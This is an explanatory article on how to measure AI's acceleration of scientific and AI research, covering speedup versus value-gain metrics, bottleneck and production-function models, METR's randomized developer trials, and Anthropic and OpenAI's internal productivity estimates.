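# Measuring how much AI accelerates research in different scientific fields

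## What it means for AI to speed up research

Measuring how much artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up research means comparing the progress researchers make with AI to the progress they would have made without it. The tools range from chatbots and coding agents, which draft text and write programs, to specialized models that predict the shape of a protein or next week's weather. Scientists have adopted them quickly. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day.

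Economists want to measure the effect because discovery drives long-run growth and some of them think new ideas have been getting harder to find. AI companies and people who study the risks of AI pay particular attention to AI research itself, because faster research would produce better AI, which could speed up the research again. There is no agreed unit for measuring the speedup, and published figures for a single AI company in 2026 range from less than 2 to 8, depending on what is measured.

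### Four readings of one claim

The claim "AI doubled this laboratory's productivity" could mean several things, each with its own measure: tasks take half as long, the laboratory publishes twice as many papers, its results are worth twice as much, or its field is advancing twice as fast.

*Speedup* is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. An *output count* is the number of research products, such as papers, patents or deposited protein structures. *Value gain* is the value of a researcher's work with AI divided by its value without AI, whichever tasks the researcher chooses in each case. *Acceleration* is the rate of research progress with AI divided by what the rate would have been without it. An acceleration of 2 means a field makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years without AI.

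AI can speed up one part of a researcher's work much more than the whole. Suppose a microbiologist spends 20 hours a week at the bench growing bacteria and 20 at the computer analysing results and writing. If AI cuts the computer work to 5 hours, that work is done 4 times as fast, but the week's work as a whole is done only 1.6 times as fast, since it now takes 25 hours instead of 40.

Suppose a researcher has 15 free hours, but other groups have booked all the remaining bench time. She spends the hours on short re-analyses of old public data and publishes six of them a year on top of her four usual papers. She now publishes 2.5 times as many papers as before. If each re-analysis is worth a tenth of a usual paper, the total value of her output is only 1.15 times what it was. Her field moves no faster, because it is waiting for a difficult experiment on antibiotic resistance.

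Now suppose she can get the bench time. She drops two of her usual papers and runs the difficult experiment, which turns out to be worth five of them. She publishes three papers instead of four, so her output count falls by a quarter, but her value gain is 1.75. If the field gets its answer after four years instead of six, the acceleration on that question is 1.5. The speedup on her old work is still 1.6.

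Of the four, value is the hardest to observe, and most attempts to measure it rely on asking people. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, about both speed and value. The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording of the question. One would expect the value figure to be lower if people use AI partly for work that is quick but not very important. The figures themselves are less reliable than the direction of the gap, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and participants in an earlier METR experiment had overestimated AI's effect on their own working time by 40 percentage points on average.

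How much AI appears to speed up research depends on what is counted. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews five kinds of evidence on research productivity. Publications per researcher have risen, citations have shifted towards AI-assisted work, and experiments on writing and coding show clear gains. But measures of novelty have not risen similarly, and breakthroughs have not kept pace with the number of papers.

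Even a figure labeled "productivity" may be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its technical staff estimated they were about 4 times as productive with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would be with no AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* lists three things this could mean. The AI could be as valuable to the company as having everyone work 4 times as fast at everything, including meetings. It could be as valuable as having 4 times as many staff, which would help much less. Or the particular tasks staff did last week could have taken 4 times as long without AI, and those may include what METR (2026) calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them easy. For the first meaning, Redwood's guess was about 1.55 times, with low confidence.

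### The counterfactual

Speedup, value gain and acceleration are all defined relative to the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same researchers or the same field without AI. Nobody can observe the counterfactual. A before-and-after comparison uses the past as a substitute, which works only if nothing else would have changed in the meantime. But research changes a great deal even without AI. For example, the number of articles published worldwide each year rose by almost half, from roughly 1.92 million in 2016 to 2.82 million in 2022, and nearly all of that rise came before the public could use ChatGPT.

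In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) cite those totals and then analyze a more recent surge. On arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journal publication, the mathematics section listed 47,127 entries from January to August 2026, 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025. To estimate how many entries to expect, they used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other sections of the site. They used 18 sections and chose the weights so that the average tracked mathematics closely from 2018 to 2025. This method estimated 42,113 entries, so the actual count was 11.9% higher than expected. Extending mathematics' own trend from before ChatGPT gave an excess of 36.8%, or 62.1% when the trend line started in 2020 instead of 2018.

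The estimate of the same surge is therefore 12%, 34%, 37% or 62%, depending on what replaces the missing counterfactual. The synthetic control is the most careful of these methods, but even its 11.9% is not the effect of AI, because physicists and computer scientists use AI too. If AI had raised posting by the same share in every section of the site, the estimate would have been about zero. The 11.9% measures how much more posting grew in mathematics than in neighbouring fields. The case that AI caused this difference depends on other evidence, such as the timing of the break and the growing ability of AI models to do mathematics that a computer can check.

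Isolating AI's effect is no easier inside a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with access to the company's staff and internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's central figure is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, on an index that combines many tests. This ratio covers all causes of faster progress, so METR had to judge how much of the increase AI had caused, and guessed perhaps 80%. Outsiders can do little to check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's programmers also had a coding agent from February 2025, in the middle of the earlier period, so the baseline includes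 work done with AI.

Anthropic's interpretation of an earlier bend in the same index shows how much that judgement matters. In April 2026, the company found that the index's rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it placed the break in the trend. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

The meaning of "without AI" also varies between studies. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports interviews with 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance. Some of these studies gave the comparison group an internet search engine, and others gave it human experts or different software. A speedup over researchers with a search engine is a different quantity from a speedup over researchers with a good programming environment, even if both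 are reported as "the effect of AI".

### Ways to estimate it

A *randomized experiment* assigns AI access by chance, so the groups differ on average only in that access. METR (2026) describes a trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked on tasks that were randomly assigned to allow or forbid the AI tools of early 2025. The tasks took 19% longer with AI than without.

Any such estimate comes with a *confidence interval*, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, allowing for chance. In METR's trial, the interval was 2% to 39% more time with AI. When some of the same programmers took part in a second trial later that year, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the interval was from 38% less to 9% more, so the data were also consistent with AI making no difference to their speed.

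A *selection effect* is a bias that arises when the people or tasks observed with AI differ from those observed without it. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers in METR's second trial said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. AI would probably have helped most on these tasks, so leaving them out probably hid some of the speedup. Selection effects can just as easily make a speedup appear where there is none, for instance when the scientists who adopt AI first are those who already published the most.

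When researchers can't randomly assign access to AI, they often use *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in a group that has AI with the change in a group that doesn't. For example, a university might give AI to its chemists this year and to its physicists next year. If the chemists go from 100 papers to 130 while the physicists go from 100 to 120, the estimated effect is 10 extra papers, not 30. This estimate is valid only if the chemists' output would have grown at the same pace as the physicists' without AI, and if the physicists don't borrow the chemists' tools, which would shrink the difference. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought companies were wasting a good opportunity to use this method, since they often release products in stages anyway. The people still waiting make a fair comparison group if the order of release depends on server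 capacity or geography rather than on how keen users are.

### Task, researcher and field

All these designs can be applied to a single task, to everything a researcher does, or to a whole field. Most of the experiments study single tasks, although people mostly hope that AI will speed up whole fields.

Speeding up a task does not necessarily make a researcher more productive. The task may take up only a small part of the week, and AI also creates some new work. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported saving nearly 7 hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported spending substantial time checking AI output and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Laboratory testing is the *bottleneck* here, meaning the step that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the whole process. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025)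 divides research into generating questions, ideas and designs and then testing them, and a bottleneck at any stage can limit overall productivity.

The gain can shrink again between the individual researcher and the field. In the best-documented case, Anthropic, staff estimated a fourfold gain in their own productivity, but the company put the effect on its overall progress at less than 2, mainly because promising ideas still need large amounts of computing power to test. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher with whom some colleagues disagree, started instead from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was 8 times what it had been in 2021–2024. Using a production function, a formula that relates output to its inputs, Kwa estimated that this meant about 2.8 times the output per researcher and about 1.8 times the overall pace of research and development. The estimate rests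 on the debatable assumptions that half of a researcher's time goes to code and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. But any calculation of this kind will give a smaller gain at each broader level unless AI speeds up the other inputs as well.

AI can also speed up individual researchers more than it speeds up their field. In an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues (2026), cited by Castellacci and colleagues, scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics that scientists studied collectively shrank by 4.63%. Some of the difference in output surely reflects which scientists chose to use AI rather than the effect of using it. But if many people use AI to move into the same data-rich areas, each can publish more without the field's knowledge growing in proportion. Conversely, a single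 database of predictions can move a field forward even if most of its researchers never run an AI model themselves.

Scientists tend to skip these steps when they forecast AI's effect on research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Of those who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that research tasks would go faster.

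### Benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. It measures what a system can do on those problems, but Paskov and colleagues note that benchmarks alone poorly predict how research changes when people use the system.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows how much a speedup on a benchmark can differ from a speedup in research overall. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. With the same model, however, staff thought they were 4 times as productive, and the company estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast. The test has a clear goal and an automatic score, which everyday research often lacks. In one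 working session at Anthropic, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user caught four separate factual errors, and errors kept turning up after the user had twice asked for a fact-check. The benchmark does not count the time people spend catching such errors.

A further complication in AI research is that benchmark scores are also used to measure the field's output. The index behind METR's figure of 1.9 is made up of such scores. A new model's score is evidence about the research that went into building it, which people did with the help of older models. The new model's own effect on the speed of research shows up only later, in the models that come after it.

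## Time saved, value added and bottlenecks

A simple formula shows how much a bottleneck limits the speedup of a researcher's whole week. Suppose that before AI, a share p of working time went to tasks that AI now makes s times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the first part shrinks from p to p/s. What used to be a week's work now takes (1 − p) + p/s of a week, so the speedup of the whole is

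1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a whole program will run if they speed up one part of it.

If AI makes 40% of a researcher's work 10 times as fast, what used to take a week takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of a week, a speedup of 1.56. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 60% would remain, so the speedup could not exceed 1.67. Making the same tasks 20 times as fast raises the speedup only to 1.61, while making 60% of the work 10 times as fast raises it to 2.17. If checking the AI's output adds a tenth of a week, the original speedup falls from 1.56 to 1.35.

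The formula can also be used to check claims about productivity. For someone to do the old week's work 4 times as fast, AI must speed up at least 75% of it, because the remaining tasks take as long as before. If AI makes its share of the work 10 times as fast, that share must be at least 83%. That is high for a job that includes meetings, arguments about results and decisions about what to try next.

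### Old tasks and new tasks

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice, they do more of whatever AI makes quicker, so the answer to "How much faster are you?" depends on whether they compare times for the tasks they did before using AI or the tasks they do now. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's staff surveys have their current tasks in mind, which would inflate their answers.

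METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. The site takes 4 hours, a tenth of the working week, and would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The rest of the week's work is unchanged, so without AI the full week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, and the academic can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9. But if the website is worth no more than 4 hours of ordinary work, the value gain is 1, meaning no gain.

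The two answers can differ widely even when the extra work is useful. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on code, and AI makes her 8 times as fast at it. If she still spends half her time on code, she writes 8 times as much of it and does as much of everything else as before. Her speedup is 1.78 on the old week's tasks and 4.5 on the new week's tasks. Her value gain should be between the two. It is at least 1.78, because she could have done the old mix of tasks that much faster and chose something else. It is at most 4.5, because she did not think the extra code was worth writing when it took 8 times as long. This assumes that she chooses well and that she could have done the new tasks before, though slowly. When AI makes a valuable task possible for the first time, a speed measure can miss the gain.

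### Asking people about value

METR surveyed technical workers from February to April 2026, asking one question about speed and three about value. One of the three asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of them, also without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third asked for a fraction of the value and was worded so that the answer should roughly match the answer in months.

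The median answers were 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value, a smaller gap than METR expected. The value questions about months and fractions should have given about the same result but did not. METR also expected larger numbers for copies than for months, since people who split up a job get in each other's way, but found no clear sign of this. Respondents seem to have reported an impression of AI's usefulness rather than calculating a quantity.

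The participants were also not a random sample. METR recruited them through GitHub, X, academic directories and its own contacts, and paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People who used AI more reported larger gains, so a sample with many heavy users probably overstates the typical gain.

METR looked more closely at the seven people who gave at least two value answers of 10 or more. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their own speed in METR's experiments. Past gains are no easier to judge. The median respondent estimated a value gain of 1.3 for March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial, which centred on that month, had believed in a gain of about the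 same size when AI had in fact slowed them down.

### From lines of code to research output

Kwa avoids the problem of self-reports by starting from a count, the 8-fold rise in code merged per person at Anthropic by the second quarter of 2026. When Anthropic published the figure, it warned that the rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The figure is also an average, total code divided by the number of people who had contributed any in the past year, so it doesn't describe the median engineer.

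To get from code to research, Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas function, the most common production function in economics:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of what colleagues and others found reasonable. If the amount of code rises 8-fold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is the value gain of the researcher in the example above, and it lies between 1.78 and 4.5. Extra code has diminishing returns in this model, so doubling code alone raises output by only 41%.

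Cobb-Douglas fixes how easily extra code can make up for less of other work. The more general *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) model allows any degree of substitution. At one extreme, more code is useless without more of the other work, and vice versa, which gives exactly the bottleneck formula. At the other extreme, a researcher can freely replace one with the other.

The estimated gain per researcher depends little on where research falls on this scale. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers spend the time they save on other work, so they would have produced 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding much faster. In one of Kwa's cases, coding is 23 times as fast and takes up only 17% of their time, and the gain is 2.75-fold. If the two are good substitutes, researchers move almost all their time into coding. Coding then needs to be only 4.2 times as fast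 to produce 8 times as much code, and the gain is 3.07-fold. The two gains are close partly by luck, because the estimate is most stable when output has risen about 7.4-fold and varies more for much larger or smaller increases.

The 8-fold rise also rules out the left-and-right-shoes extreme, provided that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. At that extreme, researchers who spent half their time on code could at most double their code output, however fast coding became. So the bottleneck formula underestimates the speedup here, because it doesn't account for people reorganizing their work around what AI does well.

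The share of time spent on coding matters much more. Kwa keeps it at 0.5 throughout but says a more thorough analysis should vary it. At 0.3, the Cobb-Douglas gain falls to 1.87, and at 0.7 it rises to 4.29. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divided their time before they had coding agents.

### How much of the code counts

AI may speed up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding. When Kwa assumes a much smaller speedup for high-stakes coding, the gain per researcher falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

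A bigger worry is that AI writes more lines to do the same job. In METR's experiment with open-source programmers in early 2025, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing by the middle value, 1.83, reduces Anthropic's 8-fold rise to 4.4-fold, and the two-part model then gives a gain of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa replies that wordiness cannot explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 and 8 times the old level within two quarters, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. This is a fair point about the later growth, but wordiness could still account for some of the first 2.5-fold rise. The evidence about the newer models is also anecdotal, and people who no longer have time to read their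 code may let it grow longer still.

Some of the code is also only slightly useful. METR staff now generate tools that map the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Diminishing returns account for part of this, but only if people divide their time sensibly. If they write more code because they enjoy coding with AI, the models overestimate the code's value.

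Kwa estimates a gain per researcher of about 2.5 and thinks only very large effects of these kinds would bring it below 2. That seems too confident. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the gain drops below 2 if the real increase in code is less than 4-fold. Discounting the measured increase by half is enough to bring it down to that level, and wordiness alone could account for that. The discounts also multiply. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it nearly worthless, which would leave around 2.5 times as much real code and a gain per researcher of about 1.6.

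The estimate may also be too low, because it assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made all the other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic has some evidence of such help. Its staff collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what to do next. A separate copy of Claude that knew how the session had ended judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI may therefore be useful as a second opinion, but these results don't measure how much it speeds up researchers' thinking.

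### What computing power does to the estimate

An AI company's overall pace of research also depends on its computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Kwa cites, suggests that this pace might be roughly the gain per researcher to the power 0.55, times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. By this formula, with computing power held constant to isolate the part due to AI, a gain of 2.83 per researcher makes research as a whole about 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the pace would take a gain of about 3.5.

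Anthropic has a very different figure for that last step. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model and its risks, it estimated that a doubling would require a gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one its staff perceived, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research objected that, under a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a doubling would require only about an eightfold gain. It asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or have outsiders review it.

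The table expresses each position as a simple power, as in Greenblatt's formula. It shows the overall pace that results from Kwa's figure of 2.83 and from the staff's own estimate of 4.

| Position | Gain per researcher needed for a doubling | Implied exponent | Overall pace if the gain is 2.83 | Overall pace if the gain is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, cited by Kwa | 3.5 | 0.55 | 1.77 | 2.14 |
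| AI Futures Project, cited by Redwood Research | 8 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 1.59 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 | 0.19 | 1.22 | 1.30 |

The disagreement about this exponent matters as much as the disagreement about how much code counts. If staff were right about their fourfold gain, Anthropic's research had already more than doubled its pace in April by Greenblatt's figure, but had sped up by less than a third by Anthropic's. Redwood Research allows that Anthropic may instead treat the survey as a rough gauge of mood and expect staff to be answering "40" by the time progress doubles. That would be harmless, but then the survey couldn't be used to calculate the overall pace.

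All of these figures leave out progress that comes from buying more computers. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year without any help from AI. If a company's computing power grew 8-fold while AI raised the gain per researcher to 3.5, its research would move 5.1 times as fast as before, but AI would account for only a twofold acceleration.

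### What Anthropic has said since

In an earlier survey, staff at Anthropic reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive. The surveys for the two models before Mythos Preview had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small size, its coarse questions and their framing. The fourfold estimate came from a larger poll, in which 130 people answered questions about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording should exclude some of the extra tasks that inflate such estimates, but Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

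In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, people at Anthropic credited it with several major research contributions. On inspection, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the effect of AI was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace, and that AI helped mostly with engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa considers this compatible with a gain of 2.83 per researcher, because that figure doesn't measure overall pace. But the corresponding gain in overall pace is 1.77, which it would be odd to describe as "well short" of 2. Anthropic's statement fits better with a smaller gain per researcher, or with a lower exponent for converting that gain into overall pace. Anthropic keeps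 most of its internal measures private for competitive reasons, so outsiders can't tell which it has in mind.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the company's research as significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September, with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. METR's October assessment is the closest thing to an outside check. If AI caused 80% of the increase behind its figure of 1.9, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7.

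That is close to Kwa's 1.77, but the agreement is weak support because METR had to guess so much. Anthropic's statements also call for some caution, because a doubling is one of the two conditions under which its safety policy treats AI research as automated. The company therefore has more at stake in whether the figure is above or below 2 than in its exact value.

### Share, gain and bottlenecks

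The economist Benjamin Jones describes AI's effect on research in terms of the share of research tasks that AI can do, the gain on those tasks, and the bottlenecks that remain. The share and the gain correspond to p and s in the bottleneck formula. The bottlenecks hold research back less when researchers can work around them, which the CES model describes. This account is useful for comparing fields because a field can score high on one of the three factors and low on another. AlphaFold, for example, brought an enormous gain in predicting the shapes of proteins but left the surrounding laboratory steps largely unchanged.

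AI companies have begun to publish data on time saved, value added and bottlenecks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted the text that its researchers' coding agents produced into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. The amount of text grew in all six phases between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. AI's share of research tasks is therefore growing, though unevenly.

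OpenAI's agents succeeded more often as the year went on, including at harder tasks. But people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human 4 to 8 hours. The company's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday measures the work put into research rather than the gain from it, since an agent can spend a long time on something of little value.

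The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a lot too, so AI may explain only part of the increase. The company names computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate as the likely bottlenecks. It expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments, but gives no figure for that progress. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes most of the code, and staff come up with more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

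When bottlenecks shift like this, the share of AI-assisted work is hard to measure afterward. In the first example of this section, AI made 40% of the researcher's work 10 times as fast. If she keeps the same mix of tasks, that part now takes only 6% of her time. Putting 6% from a survey of her current week into the formula would give a speedup of 1.06 instead of 1.56. If she writes far more code because it now takes less time, the same survey could lead to an overestimate. The formula requires the division of time from before AI arrived, which is getting harder to find out in fields where scientists already use AI every day.

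## Experiments that give researchers AI at random

Randomized experiments don't rely on researchers' memories of how they worked before AI. They have mostly found smaller gains than people report, and one found a loss. The experiments take so long that researchers have often moved on to newer models before the results appear.

### What to assign by chance

Experimenters can randomly assign AI to tasks, to people or to papers. If each programmer does half their tasks with AI and half without, differences in skill between programmers largely cancel out, and a small group can give a usable estimate. But everyone must be willing to work without AI half the time. Assigning AI to people avoids the switching, but people differ so much that the experiment needs many more of them.

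AI can also influence the group working without it. A chemist with AI may share what she learns from it with a colleague who is supposed to work without it. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, advise experimenters to consider this when choosing the unit of randomization. If researchers in a laboratory work closely together, that could mean giving AI to all of them or to none.

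Experimenters must also decide whether to set the tasks themselves. A fixed task makes results easy to compare, but it may not resemble real work. In one early experiment, programmers with AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in the AI models' training data. When people choose their own tasks, the work is real, but it is harder to measure how much they do. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks. Some of that increase may come from people splitting the same work into smaller tasks.

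Finally, the effect of being offered AI differs from the effect of using it. Experimenters control only the offer. They can't simply compare users with non-users, because of selection effects, but they can estimate the effect of use from the effect of the offer:

effect of using AI = effect of the offer / share of people who use AI because of the offer

Suppose a university offers AI to 100 researchers, 25 use it, and the average saving across all 100 is one hour a week. The saving per user is then four hours a week. This calculation assumes that the offer changes nothing for the other 75 and that nobody in the comparison group uses AI. A university deciding whether to buy licences needs the one-hour average, while a researcher deciding whether to use the tool needs the four-hour figure.

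### METR's first trial

The best-known experiment on programmers randomly assigned AI to individual tasks from the programmers' own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

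Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the flip, AI could not affect how they divided up the work. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest of the time. METR paid them $150 an hour and measured

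change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On average, the tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but the developers' forecasts suggest that these tasks happened to be slightly harder. After METR used the forecasts to correct for this, the slowdown was 19%, which is a speedup of 0.84. Even with 246 tasks, chance differences between the groups can change the result considerably.

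The 19% is the effect of allowing AI. In the screen recordings that METR analysed, developers used no AI in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. If that share holds for all tasks, then by the formula above, using AI increased the time taken by roughly 23%.

The recordings also show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They also spent slightly more time doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated.

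METR considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including that developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and that the AI lacked context about each project's unwritten rules. METR found evidence against six others. An unfamiliar editor does not seem to be the cause, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. But the study had so few developers that evidence from any subset of the tasks is only suggestive.

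The result should not be applied to all programmers, let alone to researchers in general. METR expected that AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* models what similar trials might find if the effects of AI varied between them as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The results could then range from 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability that AI slows developers down on average was only 66% to 79%. METR's interval of 2% to 39% more time is much narrower because it doesn't allow for that variation.

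### What people believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut it by 20%, a speedup of 1.25. Outside experts were even further off. METR described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted savings of 39% and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

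The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 is a perfect match. But they misjudged the effect of AI, perhaps because nobody does the same task both ways. A developer who finishes a task with AI in two hours never learns that it would have taken an hour and forty minutes without it. Some developers also said working with AI took less effort, and easy work may seem quicker than it is.

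Researchers' estimates could have the same problem when no group does the same work without AI, as in *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026). The climate scientists in that study wrote a scientific assessment with an AI system. All of them reported that it had made them at least twice as fast, and 31% said more than 10 times. METR's developers overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5. If the climate scientists did the same, a reported speedup of 2 would mean an actual speedup of 1.3, and a reported 10 would still mean almost 7. There is no particular reason to expect the same error in a different kind of work, but the large estimates could be quite wrong and still reflect a real gain.

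### METR's second trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects contributed more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted the method. The table converts METR's results into speedups, where a figure above 1 means AI saved time.

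| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup | Interval as a speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

The second trial does not establish whether AI saved any time, but METR thinks the true speedup is probably higher than these figures, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

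More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, so the trial missed many of the people who expected AI to help them most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Many who did take part held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

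Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% for seven of them and to half an hour for each of the other three. All ten tasks take 20 hours without AI and 14.1 hours with it, a speedup of 1.42. If the developer submits only the first seven to the trial, the measured speedup is 1.11. Even with fair random assignment and correct arithmetic, that result applies only to the tasks where AI helps least.

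Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. If people drop the hardest of these tasks, the measured time without AI will be too short.

Coding agents caused a further problem, because a developer can start an agent on one task and do something else while it runs. Suppose two tasks would take an hour each by hand, and a developer using agents does both in the same hour. If she records an hour for each, the trial shows no time saved, although the work took half as long. METR could not rely on the times reported by developers who worked this way.

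Later analysis cannot recover the tasks that developers never submitted. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a search for larger effects in the data, found a speedup of about 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The highest estimate for any developer was 25%. These figures are far below the several-fold gains that some developers report, but the tasks most likely to show such gains are missing from the data.

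### Trials without an AI-free group

METR (2026) listed six other ways to study the question. It could run shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with better pay, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could assign AI to developers rather than tasks, which would stop them from choosing tasks based on whether the coin flip allowed AI, but would probably lead more of them to refuse. It could also give everyone the same fixed task. The other three options, which don't require a trial of people, are to study records of how developers use AI, improve questionnaires, and test what AI agents can do alone. METR had already studied such records, using 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with Claude Code to find an upper limit on the time the agent could have saved them.

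In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning (training an existing AI model further) as much as possible. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

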